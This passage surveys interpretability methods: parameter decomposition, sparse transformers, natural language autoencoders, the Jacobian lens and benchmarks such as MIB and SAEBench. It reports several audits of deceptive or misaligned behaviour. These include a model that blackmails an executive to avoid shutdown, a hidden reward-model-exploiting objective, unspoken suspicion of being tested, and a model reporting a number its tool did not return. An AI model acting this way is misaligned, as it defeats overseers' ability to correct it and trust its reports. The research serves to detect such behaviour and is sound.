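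A small invented matrix shows the idea. Let W have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and suppose the layer's input is (0.6, 0.8) on texts about sport and (−0.8, 0.6) on texts about law. Multiplying by W gives (1, 0) for sport and (0, 1) for law. All four weights take part in both results, so no single weight has a meaning of its own. We can split W into its rows or its columns:

| Split of W | Contributions on sport | Contributions on law |
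|---|---|---|
| Top row, bottom row | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| Left column, right column | (0.36, −0.48), (0.64, 0.48) | (−0.48, 0.64), (0.48, 0.36) |

Both splits add up to W, but only the split into rows lets us delete a part on each kind of text without changing the result. Parameter decomposition would therefore split W into rows. If the inputs had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would have split the same matrix into columns. The method explains the network's actual weights, but how it divides them depends on the data.

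Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey, one of the developers, compared it to "unmerging" a model, as though the network had originally been a large mixture of experts. Each part the method split the network into was a full set of the network's weights, so a thousand parts would take a thousand times as much memory as the network.

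In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues reduced these computational demands by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers rather than about 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can handle features in superposition.

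They also changed the test for whether the network needs a subcomponent. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance, g, between 0 and 1, at each position in a text. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and checks that the output stays nearly the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays at full strength, and the lower its g, the more it can be weakened, up to complete removal at g = 0.

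Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a weaker test than giving each a random strength. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant, but removing either one changes the value by 5. Random strengths reveal this because the two effects usually no longer cancel. They also discourage feature splitting. If a decomposition replaced one general subcomponent with ten narrow copies and marked only one as important at a time, the other nine would still be added at random strengths and make the output far too large.

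### Decomposing a small language model

Random tests may miss the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the strengths that change the output most. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

L_adversarial and L_random measure how much the output changes under the two kinds of test. L_importance penalizes the total importance of the subcomponents, so that few count as necessary. L_frequency penalizes subcomponents that matter on many inputs, because a single subcomponent could otherwise perform several unrelated functions. L_remainder penalizes the size of whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original weights.

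They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the embeddings. They left the embeddings whole and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed 205 on average at each position. The next table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents switched on, and how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

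| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An account that uses only the important subcomponents thus performs about as well as the model did an eighth of the way through training. This account leaves much unexplained, but it covers almost the whole network. An earlier study replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction of an SAE with 16 million latents, and the equivalent figure was 10% of training. The comparison is rough because the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

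The decomposition does less well under a search for damaging combinations. The divergence between the altered model's output and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Setting all the matrices to zero gave a divergence of 67. The decomposition fails the strict definition, which requires that any combination of unimportant subcomponents be removable. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not say how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

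They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. However, VPD was trained to preserve the final output, while the transcoders were trained to copy each layer. When the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it did better than the transcoders when evaluated on an objective not used in training. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

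VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders was in feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main experiment, VPD kept using about 6,500 to 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. The stable number suggests that the size of the decomposition reflects the network, although it does not prove that each subcomponent is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

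### Computation inside attention

VPD can also decompose attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. In the second layer of the small model, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and earlier researchers would have called it the previous-token head. Using VPD, the researchers found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent behind this behaviour. Both are spread over several heads, so studying that one head would have revealed only part of the mechanism. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.

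Another query subcomponent shows most directly what activations can miss. It reacts strongly to most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, so anyone who looked only at its activity would label it a detector of such verbs. But removing it usually affects the output only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there". After "she" or "they", the subcomponent is just as active, but removing it usually makes little difference. This difference comes from the rest of the layer, because a query affects attention only if there is a matching key, and one of the matching key subcomponents responds to the word "it".

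Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the subcomponents to rewrite how the model predicts emoticons. In an announcement narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about", but this is still a prediction. Gemma 2 9B has more than 100 times as many parameters as their model, and transcoders already work on a commercial model, with the limits described above. Parameter decomposition has the stronger test of faithfulness and handles attention, but it has not yet been shown to keep these advantages in a large network.

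### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. An MLP neuron in Pythia-70M has 512 inputs from the residual stream, and all of them can affect it. If only five of those inputs had nonzero weights, a researcher could list everything that directly affects the neuron. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design. Weight sparsity limits the number of connections, while the TopK rule in the network trained on children's stories limits the number of active neurons.

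*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that 12% to 31% of the weights in a weight-sparse transformer have a single short description of what they are for. This standard is demanding, and none of the four weights in the invented matrix W would meet it, because each contributes to the results for both sport and law. Even so, most of the weights in a network built to be readable had no such description, and a list of descriptions would not explain how the weights work together.

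Training a transformer with most of its weights set to zero avoids one problem of faithfulness, because researchers explain the network that runs, without a replacement model or error terms. However, it requires training a new network, which can store less than an ordinary network of the same size. An explanation of the sparse network also doesn't apply to an existing model such as Claude. OpenAI researchers who worked on weight-sparse transformers in 2025 tried to link them to ordinary ones. Any such link has to translate between the activations of two networks, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that a sufficiently flexible translation could make the networks appear to match even if they compute their answers differently.

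## Can language models describe activations reliably in words?

Transcoders and parameter decomposition produce unlabeled parts, so researchers have to work out what each one means. Verbal decoders skip this step by turning an activation directly into words.

The logit lens is an early method for describing activations in words. It multiplies an activation from an intermediate layer by W_U, the matrix that turns a transformer's final vector into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works well in late layers, but the list is often meaningless in earlier ones, which can store the same content along different directions.

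### Asking questions about an activation

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model to decode its own activations. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition: "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". Researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the one they want to read, and the model's next word reveals some of what that activation contained. But ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for activations inserted from another text, so the model may distort or lose some of the content.

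LatentQA addresses this by training a model on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, researchers save an activation from a prompt that tells a model to sound triumphant, then train a second model to answer a question about how the assistant is writing. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) also trained on classification tasks and on predicting the surrounding text, and each addition improved the results. They called the trained models activation oracles. In one demonstration, a model had learned to play Taboo, hinting at a secret word without writing it. An oracle given its activations named the word, "tree".

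It is hard to tell where an oracle's answers come from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, as anyone who had read it could. The question also hints at an answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can give a plausible answer without finding anything in the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

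### Rebuilding an activation from its description

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), their main proposal, needs no questions. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes several descriptions of it.
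2. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing h, and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a few paragraphs of text in place of the list of active latents.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised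 this to 60–80%. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the verbalizer's descriptions keep the summaries' style even after the further training.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To check for such codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

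### NLAs in model audits

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is a strong result because the descriptions led to a testable prediction about something outside the model.

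They also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated this suspicion. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

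Those two cases suggest that the topic of a text can trigger a description of test awareness. More realistic prompts usually lowered the measure, which is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because rewriting a prompt changes its wording as well as what the model might believe. Steering is a better control. When the researchers added a direction for test awareness to the activations, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. The measure is therefore sensitive to that direction, but this doesn't show how often the model suspects a test without steering.

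In the auditing game with the model that exploits flaws in reward models, AI agents with an NLA sometimes found the root cause without the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. NLAs therefore have a practical advantage over semantic search, which requires that data. When the pretraining data was available, searching it was enough and the NLA added nothing.

### Accurate predictions and invented details

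Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, independently tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a language model only the description and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another language model compared each claim in the description with the text that came before the activation. The results were, in per cent:

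| Model described | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as his real name but gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

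These percentages measure how often the text supports a description's claims, not how often the claims are wrong about the model's thinking. A description that correctly named the word the model was about to write would count as unsupported if the text did not imply that word. But when the text doesn't support most of the claims readers can check, readers have little reason to trust the claims they can't check.

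Training doesn't seem to solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "dogs" for every baking recipe and "baking recipe" for every text about dogs. A reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every activation perfectly. In a real but less extreme case, an NLA description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The claim was false, but it would still point the reconstructor towards Korean history.

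*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that started from implausible descriptions, such as one calling a recipe a text about dogs. Training raised their share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In NLAs that started from plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues report that different starting points nevertheless led to similar reconstruction accuracy. This suggests that the plausibility of a description depends more on the initial summaries than on the search for a good reconstruction, though it is uncertain whether the result holds for larger NLAs.

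Chalnev's results support the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

The error can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length one pointing right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But right and left average to zero, so the expected squared error is 2 whichever direction the reconstructor guesses, with or without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", so the description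 earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

### Text, activation or the describer's own knowledge?

A description may be true without coming from the part of the activation that researchers care about. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies in which verbalizers often reconstructed the input and inferred an explanation from it. An NLA's descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't copy a long text in full, but some quote sentences from the input. Most early tests could not detect this problem, because a language model given the full text would probably have scored well on them too.

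Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests for Qwen3-8B that are harder to pass by reading the text. The work has ties to Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent. In one test, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. The description of the model's activations had to show whether the mark had caused the error, which can't be read from the text.

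Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 of the 500 training rounds, and giving the verbalizer activations from more layers didn't help either. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

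The other tests had better results. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or age group, or a book's historical period, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently contain information missing from the model's direct answers. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the verbalizer may have learned to make inferences that the model never makes. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone.

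Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. They mentioned plausible methods for solving maths problems more often early in training and then less often, even as reconstruction kept improving. When Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims about the text throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they added this reward only for the last 50 rounds. That made claims about the text more accurate, but this kind of reward can't be applied directly to claims about the model's thinking, because nobody knows which of those are true.

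In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and those of the model it came from, which reduces the influence of the text. The difference should contain little of what both models got from the text, and its description revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

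The describer's own knowledge is harder to exclude as a source of the description. In the auditing game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already contained the knowledge that reward models have biases, and it might mention them whatever the activation contained. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias, so the mentions probably depended partly on the activation. The source of the knowledge matters to a researcher who wants to know what one activation represents, though not to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden objective.

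Editing a description and rebuilding the activation from it gives some causal evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit", and the descriptions suggested that it had planned this word. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. The model used the new rhyme about half the time, but the edit might just have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number that the user had asked for. This edit didn't contain the answer, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the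 public version of the model.

### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid a separate describer altogether. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write, either now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the Jacobians from that layer to the last one over 1,000 prompts and many positions:

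J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), later layers move it to (0, 1), and W_U reads it from the second entry. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 at the middle layer, while the J-lens gives it a score of 1 because it first applies the average change, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

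The method yields one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more of these J-lens vectors than dimensions, so weighted sums of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few of the vectors, typically at most 25, and no negative weights. The part of an activation in the J-space is the point in that set nearest to the activation. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space had meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

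This small part has a large effect on some tasks. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's J-lens list contained "spider" before the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer became 6.

They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation. They found directions for concepts without using the J-lens, divided each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped one concept for another along each part. In the first task, the model named an item it had thought of, such as a sport. In the second, it answered questions that required an unstated step, as in the spider example:

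| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers | Answer changed to match the new step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space held only about 6–7% of the variance of the directions in the first task and 10–15% in the second.

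The first column is partly a product of the method, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect which words a model writes. Later layers may also be more sensitive to them. An MLP in the middle layers amplifies a J-lens vector up to about ten times as much as a random direction. But sensitivity alone would not explain why the same swap affects some tasks and not others. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it.

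Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a wide range of layers had a similarly uneven effect. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and judged grammar about as well as before. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

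The J-lens has also been useful for auditing. In a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. With the directions for these and similar words removed, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though the Hugging Face post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

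Researchers still have to interpret the words in a J-lens readout, although the readout can't contain a made-up quotation. When the model failed to suppress a thought, "damn" appeared in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that the model monitors itself, but they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear.

### What has no words

The J-lens describes activations with single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express. Barez and colleagues note that if "photo" appears, a reader can't tell whether the model represents photoperiodism or something else. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a readout for longer expressions, but some content may not correspond to any expression. When Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at the right width, it must have tracked their length, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout,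 and swapping the numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked the model for the length, the numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour could likewise run outside the J-space.

NLAs are not limited to single tokens, and they may reach information that linear methods miss. But they describe one activation at a time and can't show that a model represents the months on a circle or which algorithm it uses to add them. A model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in words, even if other methods can detect it.

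Given these limits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA descriptions for their themes, which are right more often than specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They then check their findings with other methods. For example, Opus 4.6 reported 491 even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

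A concept's absence from the descriptions is much weaker evidence. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure found this suspicion less often than simply reading the transcripts did. The random sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even at tokens next to the written suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it.

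## How can better methods be designed and tested without a known right answer?

A new way of reading activations is hard to test because nobody knows what a language model's representations are. Researchers can check one method's result against another's, but both may be wrong. One way to avoid this problem is to test methods on networks whose representations are known because somebody designed them.

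### Networks with a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Instructions that act on each position separately become MLPs, and instructions that gather information from other positions become attention heads. The compiler gives every variable in the program its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others.

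One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the text x, a, c, x, the right answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network uses an MLP to mark each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Of the 14 dimensions in its residual stream, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. A probe could detect "x" in the input dimensions before the MLP runs, so researchers can use this network to test whether a method distinguishes the input from the marks that the attention head averages.

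Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). Lindner and colleagues had tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the final output and every layer's output close to the original. The network that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

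However, a compressed network sorted numbers with nearly perfect accuracy, even though its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original network's. The original network had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. Compression made the network more realistic, but the researchers no longer had an exact answer to check methods against.

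Gupta and colleagues instead train a transformer to follow a known algorithm, assigning each step to particular attention heads or MLPs. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in the algorithm and the network, and penalize any difference between the outputs. However, components without an assigned step may still affect the output. For example, one unassigned component could add x and another could subtract it. Every test of the assigned components would succeed, but swapping the activation of only one of these two would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the activations of unassigned components too, and penalize any change in the output.

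Their collection contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task with Mary and John. When they compared circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks, an automatic search called ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison of the two methods had a much less clear result.

Researchers know the right answer for these networks only at the level of whole components. They know which attention head holds a variable, but not which direction or curve represents it. Each network also performs a single task, so it has too few features for superposition. Gupta and colleagues did not use the collection to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The training may even favour methods based on patching, since it rewards the network for responding to patches in the expected way. Lindner and colleagues call tests on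 compiled networks a "minimum bar", and tests on these networks are also a minimum bar. A method that fails on a simple network with a known algorithm is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### Common tests for language models

For ordinary language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score methods by how well their results predict the effects of interventions. To score a circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from a different input and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains:

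f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the other input, and "nothing" means every component has been replaced. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing kept, and 3 with the circuit kept, f is 0.75. f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that suppress the right answer.

The researchers calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method can't benefit from a convenient choice of size. One score is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which grows when circuits do the task either worse or better than the model does, so 0 is best. Random circuits got about 0.7 on this second score. The best overall method, which uses gradients to estimate the effect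 of patching each connection, got 0.04 or less on the task with Mary and John in all four language models.

Mueller and colleagues also included a network with a known circuit, trained in the same way as those in *InterpBench*. On this network, the best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. Patching every connection separately had given the best result on GPT-2, but here it scored only 28%, compared with 44% for random scores. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure. The failure would still have been hard to predict from the GPT-2 result.

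The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm for each task and measure interchange intervention accuracy. These are some of the averages across layers, in per cent:

| What they swapped | Position of the right choice (Gemma 2 2B) | Country of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | Carried digit in addition (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
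| Subspace found by distributed alignment search | 76 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 63 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 54 | 49 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 49 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to learn its directions, so its lead isn't surprising. SAE latents were generally no better than the activation's own entries, and this comparison is fairer because the researchers selected both with the same procedure.

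The low scores for the carried digit show a weakness in this kind of test. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may store the carry nonlinearly, or may not have such a variable at all. The second possibility fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B adds with neurons that each compute the sum for a circle of one period. A network that adds this way might not carry digits as people do, in which case a method that found no carry would be right but still get a low score.

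### Do the scores measure quality?

*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), compares only SAEs and uses eight measures, because no single number captures what researchers want from them. Some are familiar from earlier experiments, such as reconstruction, absorption, probing with a few latents, automated interpretability, and changing one fact about a city without changing others. Another tests whether suppressing latents removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while leaving other knowledge intact. Two more measure whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept and nothing else:

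- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, for instance data in which gender and profession always go together. Researchers set the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and check whether the probe gets better at recognizing professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation starts with a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers set the latents most relevant to one class to zero. If that probe loses 35 points of accuracy and the others lose 5, the score is 0.30.

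Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures, including these two. He had helped to build the benchmark. He first scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any variation came from the measure. From this he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
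|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, an SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a researcher could trust the difference.

Chanin then tested SAEs at different points in training. When he removed 500 latents, SAEs scored lower on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation the longer they had trained. He takes this as a clear sign that the measures are faulty, but that doesn't quite follow. Absorption gets worse with longer training, so an SAE can get worse in one respect while its reconstruction improves.

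His test on artificial activations avoids this objection. He trained 35 SAEs on activations built from known features and added a perfect one, which had the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and the exact strength of each. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal with 10 latents. With 500 latents, scores on this metric had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

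Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. When he varied the artificial data, the results for spurious correlation removal went from a correlation of 0.90 to one of −0.10, so nobody can say how well it works on a real model. A measure whose validity depends on unknown properties of the model can't be used to choose between SAEs. The two measures are also among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the evidence for that design now comes mainly from the other three.

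Probing was the most reliable measure, but it was poor at separating good SAEs from better ones. On the artificial data, a probe with 16 latents could detect a single feature with over 99% accuracy in nearly all the trained SAEs, even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small differences in design were even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several measures a different variant came out best each time, so the winner on those measures after a single run of each variant would have been mostly due to chance.

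### Scoring a label

Researchers also use automated interpretability for neurons, transcoder latents and parts of a network's weights. The score measures how well a language model, called the judge, can predict a unit's activity from a description of that unit, so it depends heavily on which texts the test uses.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. If we test the description "Socrates" on 1,000 random tokens, there is about a 90% chance that none of them activates the latent. In that case, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets a perfect score, even though the description misses half of what the latent does. Adding the examples that activate the latent most strongly may not help, because they might all be about Socrates.

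Overly broad descriptions can also score well because they rule out most random text. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard tests that include difficult negatives as stronger evidence than accuracy on ordinary unseen texts. They also cite a test of whether one description fits several unrelated latents equally well.

The judge can instead predict how active the unit is, often on a ten-step scale up to its highest value. A single extreme value can make this scale too coarse. If a unit's activation usually ranges from 1 to 9 but once reached 100, all its usual values fall into the lowest step, and the judge can ignore the differences between them.

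As an alternative, Zhang and Wang give the judge three texts, one each from the unit's low, medium and high range, and ask for the correct order. Random guessing would be right one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct description with one that swapped medium and high activity. The correct description scored higher all 80 times on the ranking test, 67 times on the ten-step scale, and at most 22 times on tests that covered only whether the feature was active.

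### What should a good set of units look like?

This test is part of a larger framework by Zhang and Wang, who argue that researchers have accumulated measures without first deciding what an SAE is for. They propose that its latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", the basic items that an explanation refers to. Ideally, latents would correspond one-to-one with concepts, with no concept missing and no latent unused, and few latents would be active at a time.

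Zhang and Wang evaluated over 600 SAEs and found that averages across latents hide some problems. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They ranked latents by their share of total activation and compared the top quarter with the rest. The judge ordered the three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

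They conclude that the latents that matter most to the model's computation are the least likely to have a single meaning. But the difference is small and did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs. Latents that make up a large share of the activation can also have little effect on the output, as the networks with easy and hard features showed. The overall failure rate may be the more important result, because even the better group's descriptions failed on more than a third of the questions.

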